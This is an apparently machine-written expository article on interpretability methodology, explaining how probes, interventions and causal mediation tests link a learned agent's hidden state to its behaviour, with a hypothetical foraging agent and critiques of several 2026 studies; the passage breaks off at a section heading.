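# Predictive Links and Causal Mediation: What Evidence Ties an Agent's Hidden State to Its Behaviour

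## What it means to link an agent's hidden state to its behaviour

A learned agent is a system that has learned through training how to choose actions over time. Some are reinforcement-learning policies, which are trained with rewards, and others are language models that act through software tools. An agent's hidden state is the large set of internal values it computes between receiving an input and acting. Researchers with access to the agent can read these values, and they often find that the hidden state predicts the next action. Testing whether it also helps to produce that action takes a different experiment.

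Published papers tend to blur the distinction between predictive links and causal mediation. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined 186 claims from 50 papers on the internals of models and compared the wording of each claim with what its method could establish. About half of the claims could be read as stronger than the method supported. They count these only as potential gaps, since a verb like "encodes" may just be a habit of the field. Neuroscientists have the same habit. Jones and Kording (2019), in *Quantifying the role of neurons for behavior is a mediation question*, argue that "represent" and "encode" imply a causal claim without stating it. They reason that if neurons encode a stimulus, then presumably something downstream decodes it and affects behaviour, which recordings alone rarely show.

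### A foraging agent and its parts

The difference is easier to see with an imaginary agent, a forager that moves around a grid containing food, a burrow and a hawk. The threat cue is the hawk's shadow, which falls on the squares near the forager shortly before the hawk arrives. At each step, the forager observes its surroundings, updates its hidden state, and either retreats to the burrow or stays to eat.

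What the forager takes in at one step is its *observation*. The observation covers only nearby squares, so the hawk can be close and still out of view. Researchers call such an environment partially observable, a term that also appears in *Optimal foraging strategies can be learned* (2023), where foraging becomes a reinforcement-learning problem. The *hidden state* is whatever the agent computes or carries forward internally: for the forager, a few dozen numbers that pass from one step to the next; for a language model, the activations of a layer. (Usage varies. In *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (2026), "state" refers to things like an agent's reasons, memories and vetoes, and not to activations.)

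The *policy* is the rule for choosing an *action*, usually by giving each possible action a probability. With a shadow overhead, for example, it might give retreating a probability of 95% and staying 5%. The forager's policy uses both the current observation and the hidden state. An *episode* is one run, from the forager's first step until the hawk catches it or time runs out. A *training seed* is the number that fixes the random choices made during training. Two foragers trained from different seeds can behave alike but store information about the shadow differently, or only one of them may store it at all.

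Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, trained agents much like this one, with a 512-unit recurrent memory, in an environment called ForageWorld. The agent sees 9 by 11 squares of a 96 by 96 arena, must eat, drink and sleep, and meets predators that chase it once they see it. The trained agents tended not to return to food patches where they had met more predators. The researchers could also estimate an agent's position up to 50 to 100 steps earlier or later from its hidden state at a single moment, with better than chance accuracy. To test whether the agents needed such information, the researchers trained some agents without recurrent memory, and these did much worse. Others, trained without an extra objective on position, did worse in large arenas, and their position could no longer be estimated from their hidden states. These comparisons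 show that memory matters to what training produces. They don't show what a particular agent's hidden state does at the moment of choice, because the researchers didn't edit the state of a running agent.

A *probe* is a separate, usually very simple model that a researcher trains to predict some variable from the hidden state. The agent never uses the probe's output. To probe the forager, a researcher records hidden states over many episodes, notes whether the forager retreated a few steps later, fits the probe on some episodes and tests it on the others. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026), a study of reinforcement-learning policies, sets a good example by using "recovers the state" to mean that a linear probe can recover it from the policy's features, "and nothing more."

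In an *intervention*, a researcher sets an internal value by hand and lets the rest of the computation run. With the forager, the researcher pauses the computation just before the choice, overwrites the numbers that seem to record the shadow, resumes, and checks whether the forager still goes home. Researchers in the reinforcement-learning study also intervened. They pushed the activations along the direction the probe had found and checked whether the policy's preferred action changed as expected from the environment's rules. They compared the result with the effect of a push of the same size in a random direction.

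How much an edit to a hidden state shows about behaviour depends on which outcome the researcher measures afterwards. In *Reading the Room*, Aadithiyan (2026) trained a small recurrent world model, a network that learns to predict its own next observations, five times from scratch. Aadithiyan used a probe to find a direction in the hidden state that tracks how often the network has recently made large errors. Editing that direction changed the probe's later readings in all five training runs, changed a decision about when to consult a real observation in three, and did not clearly change next-step prediction error in any. A single run could therefore have shown a clear effect on the decision or none. Aadithiyan concludes that the network uses the direction causally. This seems stronger than the evidence supports, because prediction error is the only one of the three outcomes that does not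 depend on the probe, and it did not clearly change. The first outcome is the probe's own score, the decision rule is a threshold on that score, and the actions in the analysis came from a random policy.

### Three claims about the forager

A researcher who has studied the forager might want to claim any of these:

- The state predicts retreat. From the hidden state a few steps before the choice, a probe guesses better than chance, on new episodes, whether the forager will go home.
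- Changing the state changes retreat. When the researcher overwrites the hidden state and leaves everything else alone, the forager goes home more often or less often.
- The cue's effect on retreat passes through the state. The shadow alters the hidden state, and that alteration is at least part of the reason the forager goes home.

The prediction claim can be true while the other two are false. Suppose the shadow, while still in view, reaches the policy directly through the current observation, and the forager also copies it into a number in its memory that the policy gives no weight. In 1,000 episodes, half of them with a shadow, the forager retreats in 475 of the 500 with a shadow and 25 of the 500 without. A probe that predicts retreat from the copy alone will be right in 950 of the 1,000 episodes. If the copy is then set to "no shadow" in every episode that has one, the forager still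 retreats in 475 of them, because nothing downstream uses the copy. The probe succeeded because the shadow causes both the copy and the retreat.

Something close to this happens in real networks. For one task in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe on the final layer identified the correct answer in 74% of the trials where the model had answered incorrectly, 37 times the rate of chance. The correct answer was often available in the final layer, but the probe cannot show whether that answer had no influence on the output or had some influence but was outweighed.

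Editing an agent's hidden state gives stronger evidence of its link to behaviour than decoding it does. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) studied a network that solves puzzles by updating two internal states, and found that linear probes could decode many task variables from both. Erasing the directions the probes had found changed behaviour on Sudoku and mazes only a little, about as much as erasing random directions did. Intervening on the full states had much larger effects. The network therefore depended on its hidden states, but it could largely do without the directions the probes had found.

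An edit can also suggest that the content of a hidden state matters when it does not. In *The Weight of Silence*, Kshirsagar (2026) trained a language model to play chess with "latent thoughts", internal vectors that the model feeds back to itself in place of written reasoning. Replacing these vectors with one fixed vector, or adding noise to them, did not change performance, and removing them reduced it mildly. Setting them to exact zeros cut the fully trained model's share of legal moves from 61% to 9%. A researcher who had tried only the zeros would have concluded that the model relied on what the vectors contained. Evidence that changing a state changes behaviour therefore applies only to the particular change tested.

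The intervention claim can also hold without the mediation claim. For example, the forager might have a memory of injury, stored as a number that its policy reads. Raising that number makes the forager head for the burrow even when there is no shadow. But the shadow doesn't change the number, so the shadow must affect retreat some other way. Mediation requires the shadow to change the state, and that change to alter what the forager does.

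Whether a mediation claim is informative also depends on which part of the hidden state it refers to. If the forager's policy read only the hidden state and not the current observation, the shadow's entire effect on the current action would pass through the hidden state. A claim about the whole state would then be true by construction, and so uninformative. The claim becomes informative when it concerns one part of the state, or the state several steps earlier, since later observations can affect the action without passing through that earlier state.

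Jones and Kording list four kinds of evidence that together make mediation more believable: the activity correlates with the stimulus and the behaviour, silencing it abolishes the behaviour, switching it on produces the behaviour, and no parallel stream carries the same activity. The forager's unread copy of the shadow meets only the first. Jones and Kording were writing about brains, where an experimenter records a tiny fraction of the neurons and any of the others could be producing the behaviour. This recording problem mostly goes away with an artificial agent, but parallel streams remain a problem, and the parts of a network also interact. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the standard estimate of what one component carries also includes effects that depend on the state of other components.

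Evidence from Othello-GPT, a network that predicts moves in the board game Othello, supports both the prediction claim and the intervention claim. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) recounts that probes can reconstruct the board from the network's activations with low error. When researchers edited the activations, the predicted moves shifted towards what would be legal on the altered board. A shift in that direction is hard to explain as general damage to the network.

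*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) states directly that a representation can affect behaviour even when the tested probe cannot decode it. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) used a probe to look in a language model for traces of the path the model had not chosen. The probe got 2% of 293 test pairs right, against 19.5% for a baseline that used only the text and the observed choice. Sion does not conclude that the model lacks such traces. The result shows only what that probe could find in those cases, and another instrument might do better.

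### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels, which the short note *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy* calls seeing, doing and imagining. At the first level, association, a researcher asks how much more to expect a retreat after observing a particular hidden state. At the second, intervention, the researcher asks whether the forager will retreat if its hidden state is set to that value. Counterfactual questions, at the third level, are about something that has already happened, such as whether a forager that saw a shadow and went home would have stayed if its hidden state had been different. An answer at a higher level can also be used at the levels below, but Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* that data from one level almost always leave questions at higher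 levels unanswered. A million more recorded episodes would make the probe's score more precise but would not show what editing the hidden state does. To work that out without the experiment, a researcher has to add assumptions about which variables affect which.

The prediction claim about the forager describes an association, and the claim about changing its state describes an intervention. The usual precise definition of mediation is counterfactual. It concerns what the forager would have done with no shadow in view but with its hidden state as the shadow would have left it, a combination that never occurs in a normal run. Nobody can observe the equivalent for a patient with a headache. A simulated forager is easier to study because a researcher can save an episode, reload it with the same random numbers and run it again with one value replaced. Joshi and colleagues caution that such a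 result holds for the run in question, and that extending it to other inputs requires a model of how the parts of the system depend on one another.

Some researchers deliberately claim only an association between hidden states and behaviour. *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (2026) reports that language agents' hidden states just before an action carry information about an upcoming need for memory, and its claims are explicitly predictive rather than causal. This is a good use of a probe, because a system that warns of a coming retreat or fetches a record before the agent needs it requires only reliable predictions.

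### Composition-bounded links

Whether a predictive link holds up depends partly on its composition, meaning the mix of cases that the measurement pools or the separate links that a researcher chains together to reach it. As a working definition, a link is "composition-bounded" if the researcher claims it only as far as that mix and that chain allow. The term is not established in the study of learned agents, and in complexity theory *Monte Carlo to Las Vegas for Recursively Composed Functions* (2026) uses it for an unrelated property of measures on functions.

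Suppose the forager retreats in 80% of episodes in open arenas and 20% in sheltered ones. If its hidden state records only the kind of arena, a probe on an equal mix of the two will predict correctly whether it retreats 80% of the time. Within open arenas, the same probe predicts a retreat in every episode, so it cannot distinguish the episodes where the forager retreats from those where it does not. The hidden state is therefore linked to retreat across the mixture, but not within either kind of arena.

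The same problem arises when researchers try to predict language agents' failures, since a probe may detect how hard the task is rather than whether a particular run is going wrong. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) addresses this by putting all runs of a task in either the fitting set or the test set, and by scoring the probe within each task.

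Showing that A predicts B and that B predicts C also doesn't establish that A predicts C. One experiment may show that the shadow predicts a number in the forager's memory, and another that this number predicts retreat. If the number tracks the shadow in some episodes and predicts retreat in different ones, both findings are correct, but the shadow may not predict retreat.

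## Testing whether the hidden state predicts behaviour

To test a predictive link, the researcher first decides exactly what to predict. For the forager, this could be "it enters the burrow within the next five steps". "It becomes cautious" is too vague, because the researcher could look at the results and then choose whichever definition of caution the probe happened to predict. The researcher should also fix the time gap between the state and the behaviour in advance. A state from one step before the forager reaches the burrow mostly reflects a retreat already under way, while a state from twenty steps earlier may predict nothing.

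### Preparing the data

The researcher then records hidden states from before the behaviour occurs. With a language model, this means choosing the token at which to record. Sion used the last token of the prompt, just before the model answered, and *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) also uses activations from before the model starts writing. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) used the last token of each action their agents wrote. That works for their aim of predicting whether the whole episode will fail, but it would be too late for predicting the action itself. Even for their aim, the recording sometimes comes only shortly before the episode ends, since more than a third of their episodes ended within two rounds.

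The probe's input must not include information that reveals the outcome. In *Predictive Allostatic Organization in Recurrent and Spiking Agents Under Partial Observability*, Hayes (2026) predicted whether foraging agents would complete their task. Hayes excluded reward, total return, outcome labels, resource counts and summaries of the agents' actions from the probe's input because each partly reveals the result.

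Some leaks are harder to spot. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* rebuilt a published failure predictor that examines each run when it is 25% complete. That point can only be identified after the run has ended, so using it reveals information about the run's final length. When each run was stopped after a fixed number of turns instead, the score fell from 0.63 to 0.57, where guessing scores 0.5. The final length alone scored 0.61. Sion found a leak in the prediction target. The first plan was to predict where the path the model had not chosen would end, but in all 300 pilot cases this was the place with the smallest reward printed in the prompt. Sion changed the target before studying any activations.

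The data for fitting and testing the probe must come from different episodes. Consecutive steps of an episode look much alike, so if step 11 is in the fitting set and step 12 is in the test set, the probe can succeed by recognising the episode. Other cases that resemble each other must also stay in the same set. Ruan and colleagues did this with all attempts at a task, and Sion did it with all 16 variants of each problem.

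Splitting by training seed also tests whether the link holds in agents the probe was not fitted to. The seventeenth number in one forager's memory need not play the same role as the seventeenth number in another's, so a probe on the raw numbers can fail on a new seed even if both foragers store the same information. The researcher can use features that are comparable across agents, or fit a separate probe for each agent and treat each seed's score as one observation. Hayes split by training seed and used summaries of the hidden states.

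The probe is usually a logistic regression, which multiplies each hidden value by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability. A more flexible probe might score higher, but it could also compute the answer from information that the agent never combined. Researchers must still choose, for example, which layer to use and how strongly to penalise large weights. Trying enough combinations will produce a good score by luck, so they should make these choices on a separate validation set. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, researchers fitted a probe for every combination of layer and token position, selected one, and ran it on the test set only once.

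### What ROC-AUC measures

Most of these studies report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, called ROC-AUC or AUROC. Suppose a researcher randomly picks one episode in which the forager retreated and one in which it stayed. The ROC-AUC is the probability that the probe scores the retreat episode higher, with ties counting as half.

For example, a probe might give three retreat episodes scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two stay episodes scores of 0.6 and 0.2. This makes six pairs of one retreat and one stay. The retreat has the higher score in every pair except 0.4 and 0.6, so the ROC-AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

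Accuracy can make a probe look better than it is when one outcome is much more common. If the forager stays in 90% of episodes, a probe that always predicts "stay" is right 90% of the time, yet its ROC-AUC is 0.5 because it gives every episode the same score. But ROC-AUC only measures ranking, so a probe can score well on it and still badly misestimate the probability of a retreat, which matters to anyone who wants to act on its predictions.

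### What each baseline rules out

A score above 0.5 has many possible explanations, and each baseline removes one of them.

In a shuffled-label baseline, the researcher reassigns the outcomes at random, then fits and tests the probe as before. This shows what score the procedure produces when there is no link to find, so it guards against luck and some errors in the procedure. The shuffle has to preserve the structure of the data, so if all steps of an episode share an outcome, the researcher should shuffle outcomes across whole episodes. This baseline is easy to beat, because a hidden state that contains anything related to the outcome, however trivial, will beat it.

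**The current observation.** The probe receives the forager's current observation instead of its hidden state. If this probe predicts behaviour just as well, the hidden state may contain only a copy of what is in view. When the shadow is overhead, for example, a probe on the observation will predict retreat very well, so a high score for the hidden state is unremarkable.

**The observation and action history.** The forager may have seen the shadow three steps ago, so the researcher also gives the probe the recent observations and actions. Apart from any random noise in the network, the hidden state is a function of the agent's history, so an ideal predictor with the complete history would do at least as well as one with the hidden state. Sion makes a similar point about language models, whose prompts determine their activations. If the hidden state beats this baseline, that can show that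 the agent has put the information into a form that a simple probe can use.

**The agent's own output probabilities.** A probe on the final layer that predicts a retreat one step later may have recovered only the probability the policy already gave to retreating, which the researcher could have looked up. Comparing the probe with these output probabilities over a longer gap tests whether the hidden state predicts anything beyond what the agent is currently inclined to do. Ruan and colleagues ran a version of this comparison, using a behavioural baseline that combined the probabilities the agent had assigned to the words of its actions, the length of the text and the number of earlier error messages. The hidden-state probe predicted better than this baseline, and adding the behavioural measures to the probe did not improve its predictions.

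As a control, the researcher builds an untrained network of the same design, with random weights, and feeds it the observations that the trained forager received. Even a random recurrent network mixes its inputs and retains traces of recent ones, so a probe can often recover a lot from its hidden state. If the probe scores no higher on the trained network, training did not create the link.

For each of the observation, history and output baselines, the researcher should fit one probe on the baseline alone and another on the baseline plus the hidden state, and report the improvement on the test set. This is more informative than comparing the scores of a baseline probe and a hidden-state probe, because two probes can each score 0.75 while getting different episodes right.

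### Control tasks

Control tasks, which come from language research, check for a different problem: the probe may learn the task itself instead of reading information already in the hidden state. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which it kept wherever it appeared. A probe can do well on this task only by memorising the labels. They called the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control task its selectivity. In part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were more selective than multi-layer probes with similar accuracy.

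A researcher could label each square of the grid "retreat" or "stay" at random and train the probe to predict the label of the square the forager is standing on. A probe that does well on this task can recover the forager's location and memorise a list of squares. It might then predict real retreats by memorising the squares where the forager tends to retreat.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected to how Hewitt and Liang built their control tasks. A real word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same label. This can make the control task easier than the real one, and unlike natural language. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes another measure, based on how briefly the labels can be described given the representation.

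*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where selectivity, the gap between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on a control task, was misleading. The researchers probed a model by prompting it, and this method reached 74% on the control task, only about 20 points below its accuracy on the real one. That made it the least selective probe they tried, although their other tests had suggested the opposite. They attributed the contradiction to the assumption that success on a control task comes entirely from the probe. A representation that identifies each word already contains much of what the probe needs for the control task.

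More recent work designs the control around a suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will succeed when patched into another computation. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position. The researchers therefore shuffled the success labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 ROC-AUC in one model and 0.263 in the other.

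A probe on an agent's memory can be highly selective even when the memory adds nothing to the current observation. This would happen if the forager's memory contained an exact copy of the shadow in view. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property, but that standard is too lenient for an agent because a copy of the observation would meet it.

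### Why chance is a weak comparison

Sion's study shows how much can depend on the choice of baseline. In each problem, Google's 31-billion-parameter language model Gemma 4 chose between two actions. Each action led through a series of states to a reward, and the prompt described both routes rule by rule. The probe then had to identify which of six candidates was the second state on the route the model had not chosen. Sion tested the probe on pairs of problems in which that route differed, and counted a pair as correct only if the probe was right both times. Guessing would succeed in 1 pair in 36, or 2.8%.

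The probe's 2.0% was therefore no better than guessing. The baseline reached 19.5%, about seven times chance, using only seven features of the prompt's text and the model's choice of A or B, without tracing the routes. Comparing the probe with chance alone would have shown that it failed but missed the shortcuts in the text. With a slightly better probe, that comparison could have been seriously misleading. A probe that scored 10% would have beaten chance more than threefold while doing about half as well as the baseline.

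Something similar happened in Sion's exploratory follow-up work. The original probe represented each candidate by a fixed vector for its label, and could not reliably identify even states that the prompt named explicitly. Sion replaced the fixed vectors with the model's own activations at the places where the labels occurred. The new probe got 68.8% of pairs right, far above chance. But there were only two states at that depth, one on each route, so a probe could find the state on the unchosen route by identifying the one on the chosen route and ruling it out. A control that did this scored 81.8%.

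Sion then redesigned the problems so that elimination no longer worked. Each problem was now a choice between two continuations, and Sion planned to count the pairs of problems in which both answers were correct, with 25% as chance. That figure assumes that the two answers are independent. A probe that has no information about the correct answers, but always gives opposite answers to the two problems in a pair, will get both right half the time. In simulations of such a probe, the original rule produced a false discovery every time. Sion switched to scoring each problem separately against 50%, with a significance test that allowed for the dependence, and false discoveries fell to about 2%.

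With those corrections, the probe identified the unchosen continuation 52.1% of the time, which is compatible with guessing. This failure is more informative than the original one because the probe could detect similar information. It identified the first state on the chosen route among twelve candidates 88.6% of the time, and the chosen continuation 75.6% of the time. Without such checks, called positive controls, a negative result is hard to interpret.

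### The Hayes study of foraging agents

Hayes's agents closely resemble the forager. They move around a 7 × 7 grid with three resources and three threats, and must collect the resources within 40 steps without running out of energy. At each step an agent receives seven numbers: two for the noisy direction to the nearest resource, two for the noisy direction to the nearest threat, and one each for its energy, the time elapsed and whether it is standing on a resource. It can move in four directions, stay put or consume.

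Some of the agents have an ordinary recurrent memory. Others are spiking networks, in which each unit accumulates input in a "membrane" value and emits a pulse when that value crosses a threshold. All the agents also receive a *trace*, a fading record of recent cues that Hayes built in by hand. The spiking agents also have a built-in mechanism that adjusts their activity to their energy level. Hayes calls this mechanism allostatic, after the biological term for preparing for the body's needs before they arise.

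Hayes trained agents from 20 seeds and tested them in ten versions of the environment, most of which hide, delay or degrade some of the observations. The outcome to predict was "full-safe-efficient success", which requires an agent to consume all three resources, touch threats fewer than three times, and waste few attempts to consume. The probes used 1,431 internal features measured early in each of 15,000 episodes.

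The probe predicted success best for a spiking agent, with an ROC-AUC of 0.802 against 0.498 for shuffled labels. Given one episode that would succeed and one that would fail, it ranked them correctly about four times in five. The recurrent agent had the lowest score of the five learned models, 0.715, although it was the best at the task overall. Hayes takes this as a sign that predictability and competence are different, and notes that a damaged agent can become more predictable because it always fails in the same way.

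The score of 0.802 is the highest of five models, which average 0.760. Hayes also compressed the features with principal component analysis, which replaces many features with a smaller number of combinations. This raised one spiking model's score from 0.740 to 0.813, above the 0.802. Compression cannot add information, so the probe on the full feature set was probably overfitting.

Shuffled labels are the only baseline for these headline figures, but Hayes also fitted probes to separate families of features. Averaged across models, the results from those probes are less favourable to the hidden state.

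| Features given to the probe | Average ROC-AUC for later success |
|---|---|
| Trace only | 0.841 |
| Policy output only | 0.791 |
| Internal dynamics | 0.760 |
| Built-in allostatic variables | 0.758 |
| Observation only | 0.757 |
| Observation without energy | 0.691 |
| Core dynamics (recurrent or spiking state) | 0.660 |
| Core dynamics without energy terms | 0.628 |

Hayes concludes that the early internal state contains information about later success "rather than merely reflecting the current observation." These numbers give that claim little support. Internal dynamics beat the observation by 0.003, and the core state on its own did clearly worse than the observation. The best predictor was the trace, a summary of past observations that Hayes designed, so it is much closer to a history baseline than to something the agents learned. The hidden state might still add to the observation,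 because the two could predict different episodes correctly, but testing this would require a probe on both together. Hayes does not describe a comparison with an untrained network.

The versions of the environment also differ in difficulty. The best model succeeded in 98% of episodes in the basic version, and no model succeeded in the hardest. A probe that only recognised the version would therefore do well on a mixture of versions.

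The evidence about energy is stronger. After Hayes removed all explicit energy variables, a probe on the internal dynamics still detected low energy with a score of 0.927, compared with 0.663 for the observation without its energy reading. The agents' internal states do carry information about energy, but the agents receive this information as an input at every step. Specific events were much harder to predict. Probes predicting events within the next five steps scored 0.602 for reaching a resource, 0.648 for consuming one and 0.577 for hitting a threat.

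Hayes then disabled parts of the trained agents while they ran. Preventing the membrane values from carrying over between steps lowered the success rate by 45 percentage points on average, zeroing the trace lowered it by 31, and resetting the recurrent or spiking state at every step lowered it by 21. Removing the allostatic mechanism lowered it by only 4. These results show that the agents depend on their memory, but they provide much less evidence about the patterns the probes had found, since each change disabled a whole mechanism. Success and the probe's score fell together in only 13 of 55 combinations of model and change, and zeroing the trace never lowered both.

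Hayes acknowledges most of these limits. The grid is small, the energy variable and the trace are engineered, and the study covers few kinds of network. Disabling a part after training can put the agent in states it has never encountered, and doesn't show whether the agent needed that part to learn. Hayes also accepts that probes cannot show how an agent uses the information they detect.

### Predicting failed runs

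Predicting failure is a natural use for these methods, because a reliable warning could let an operator stop a run that would fail. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) looked for activations that separate failures from successes. They studied GPT-2 small, an old language model with 124 million parameters, completing one sentence at a time, though they present the work as a step towards studying agents. Each sentence describes one person giving something to another, and the model has to supply the recipient's name. It failed on 61 of 300 prompts.

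The researchers split the model's activations into 24,576 features with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to re-express activations as a few active features at a time. One feature, automatically labelled as being about cryptographic keys, was 56 times as active on failed prompts as on successful ones. This was because the object was "the keys" in 45 of the prompts, and the model failed on 42 of these, compared with 19 of the other 255.

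Their controls undermined the finding. Switching the feature off did not improve the model's performance on those prompts. A logistic regression on the raw activations predicted failure as well as the top 100 features did (0.929 against 0.927). When they regenerated the prompts with five random seeds, "the keys" caused trouble every time, but this feature ranked first only once.

The problem would have been easier to spot early on with a baseline that uses only the prompt's text. The feature alone predicts failure with an ROC-AUC of 0.839. A rule that only checks whether the prompt contains "the keys" would score 0.838, based on the counts that Moghadasi and Ghaderi report.

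Ruan and colleagues ran three small language models, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, as agents in a crafting game and a simulated web shop, with 800 episodes for each combination of model and task. In the crafting game, probes on two of the models predicted eventual failure with scores of 0.86 and 0.81 after one round, when the behavioural baseline was barely better than chance. In the web shop, one probe started at 0.59 but reached 0.90 by the third round.

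The comparison lacks a baseline that predicts failure from the task description. Even when all attempts at a task are kept together, a probe can still detect how hard the task is, and a predictor can do well using difficulty alone. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* cites a predictor that scored 0.841 on unfamiliar programming tasks without seeing any of the agent's run.

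That study tested hidden states more strictly. It used recorded runs from two larger models, each of which had tried 500 programming tasks ten times, and took the hidden state after one, three, five and ten turns. When the comparison was limited to successful and failed runs of the same task, the probes averaged 0.513 for one model and 0.509 for the other. The procedure doesn't seem to be at fault, since a feature that contained the outcome scored 1.000, while random noise and shuffled labels stayed near 0.5. The same hidden states also predicted almost perfectly which code repository the agent was working on.

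For one of the models, the researchers also tried a baseline that used three measures of how long the run had lasted so far. With all tasks mixed together, this baseline beat the best hidden-state probe at every checkpoint, by 0.03 to 0.09, but within individual tasks it was no better than guessing.

The two studies may not contradict each other. In a separate set of 17 models, the researchers found that failures were easier to predict for weaker agents, and Ruan and colleagues used very small agents. The stricter test also had limited precision. For the model with the length baseline, it could rule out a true within-task score of about 0.55 or more, but not one of 0.53. Ruan and colleagues have several attempts at every task, so they could settle much of the question by scoring their probes within tasks.

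## Setting a pass rule that accounts for composition

The idea of scoring probes within each task can be extended to any predictive link. Preferably before collecting results, a researcher can work out what the link consists of, decide how much of it must remain after accounting for that, and write the decision down as a pass rule, or *gate*.

The working definition of a composition-bounded link, as one that the researcher claims only as far as its composition allows, has two readings:

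- The mixture reading applies to a link measured on several kinds of case. The researcher claims it only for that mix, or claims only what remains after comparing cases of the same kind.
- The chain reading applies to a link inferred from two others, such as one from the hidden state to a decoded variable and one from that variable to behaviour. The researcher claims only the range of values that those two links allow.

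### When the link comes from the mix of cases

Suppose a researcher records one number from an agent's memory early in each of 1,000 episodes and labels it "high" or "low". Half of the episodes are easy and half are hard. The number is high in 80% of the easy episodes and 20% of the hard ones. The agent succeeds in 90% of easy episodes and 30% of hard ones, whether the number is high or low. We will call this the no-link example.

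In the ten-point example, everything is the same except that the success rate is 10 percentage points higher when the number is high: 92% versus 82% in easy episodes, and 38% versus 28% in hard ones.

| Difficulty | State | Episodes | Successes, no-link example | Successes, ten-point example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | High | 400 | 360 | 368 |
| Easy | Low | 100 | 90 | 82 |
| Hard | High | 100 | 30 | 38 |
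| Hard | Low | 400 | 120 | 112 |
| Both | High | 500 | 390 (78%) | 406 (81.2%) |
| Both | Low | 500 | 210 (42%) | 194 (38.8%) |

If the researcher pools all the episodes, the state looks like a good predictor in both examples. In the no-link example, the agent succeeds 78% of the time when the state is high and 42% when it is low, but its success rate doesn't differ between the two states among episodes of equal difficulty. The pooled gap arises because the high-state episodes are mostly easy, and the agent usually succeeds in easy episodes. In the ten-point example, the pooled gap is 42.4 points, more than four times the gap at either difficulty.

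A short derivation shows how the pooled link splits. Let H be 1 when the state is high and 0 when it is low, let B be 1 for success and 0 for failure, and let C be the difficulty. The covariance of H and B is E[HB] − E[H]E[B], where E stands for an average. Applying this definition to episodes of one difficulty gives

E[HB|C] = Cov(H,B|C) + E[H|C] × E[B|C]

Averaging over the difficulties turns the left side into E[HB]. Subtracting E[H]E[B] from both sides then leaves

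Cov(H,B) = E[Cov(H,B|C)] + Cov(E[H|C], E[B|C])

The first term on the right is the average link among episodes of the same difficulty. The second term is positive when the state tends to be high at the difficulty where the agent tends to succeed, and it can be large even if the state doesn't predict success at either difficulty.

In the no-link example, the within-difficulty term is zero. The state is high 80% of the time at one difficulty and 20% at the other, which is 0.3 above and below its average of 0.5. The corresponding success rates are 90% and 30%, also 0.3 above and below their average of 0.6. The between-difficulty term is therefore 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Dividing by the variance of H, 0.25, gives a gap of 36 percentage points, which is the entire pooled difference.

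In the ten-point example, the agent still succeeds in 90% of easy episodes and 30% of hard ones overall, so the between-difficulty term is still 36 points. The within-difficulty term is the other 6.4.

In the covariance split, a real difference of ten points contributes only 6.4 because the state varies less within each difficulty than across the whole set. The researcher can get a more useful split by holding the mix fixed. High-state episodes are 80% easy. If the low-state episodes had been 80% easy too, the agent would have succeeded in 71.2% of them (0.8 × 82% + 0.2 × 28%), which is 10 points below its rate in the high-state episodes. The remaining 32.4 points, from 71.2% down to the actual 38.8%, come from the mix. Both splits are correct, but the second is more useful to someone who already knows how hard an episode is, because its ten points measure what the state adds to that knowledge.

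Pooled gaps in real data can shrink in the same way. In *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied when a language agent can safely discard its earlier written reasoning. They examined 265 moments from runs on 31 tasks and noted whether the agent had a conclusion that was in its reasoning but not yet in a file or a tool's output. When it did, the agent later rederived something, reasoned further or replanned in 67.3% of cases, compared with 36.2% when it did not. Comparing moments from the same task reduced the gap from about 31 percentage points to 19.75, and the 95% confidence interval, from 1 to 37, barely excluded zero. The groups are defined by where information is stored, not by a hidden state, but composition affects the comparison in the same way.

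Their main result also depends on the mix of tasks. Their method of compressing old reasoning raised the average reward on 260 tasks from 0.699 to 0.718, but the entire gain came from security tasks, where reward rose from 0.478 to 0.707. Reward fell on office and web tasks, and on coding tasks it fell from 0.770 to 0.706.

Pooling can also hide a link. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, ran a language agent ten times on each of 100 questions and measured how similar its hidden states were across runs at the fourth step. Questions with more similar states had runs that varied less in length (correlation −0.35). Controlling for difficulty and accuracy strengthened the correlation to −0.45, but it was −0.57 among easy questions and −0.02 among hard ones. A single adjusted figure therefore isn't enough, because these results support a claim only about easy questions. Mehta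 and Datta narrow their claim in this way, although they don't know why the link disappears on hard questions.

The success rates in Hayes's ten versions of the foraging environment allow a rough estimate of how well a probe could do by recognising the version alone. If a single agent matched the best success rate recorded in each version and met each version equally often, a predictor that used only the version would have an ROC-AUC of about 0.88. That is higher than the 0.802 for the best model's internal dynamics and the 0.841 average for probes on the trace alone. The estimate is rough because different models were best in different versions, but it shows that a version-only baseline, which Hayes does not report, could be hard to beat.

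### When the link comes from a chain

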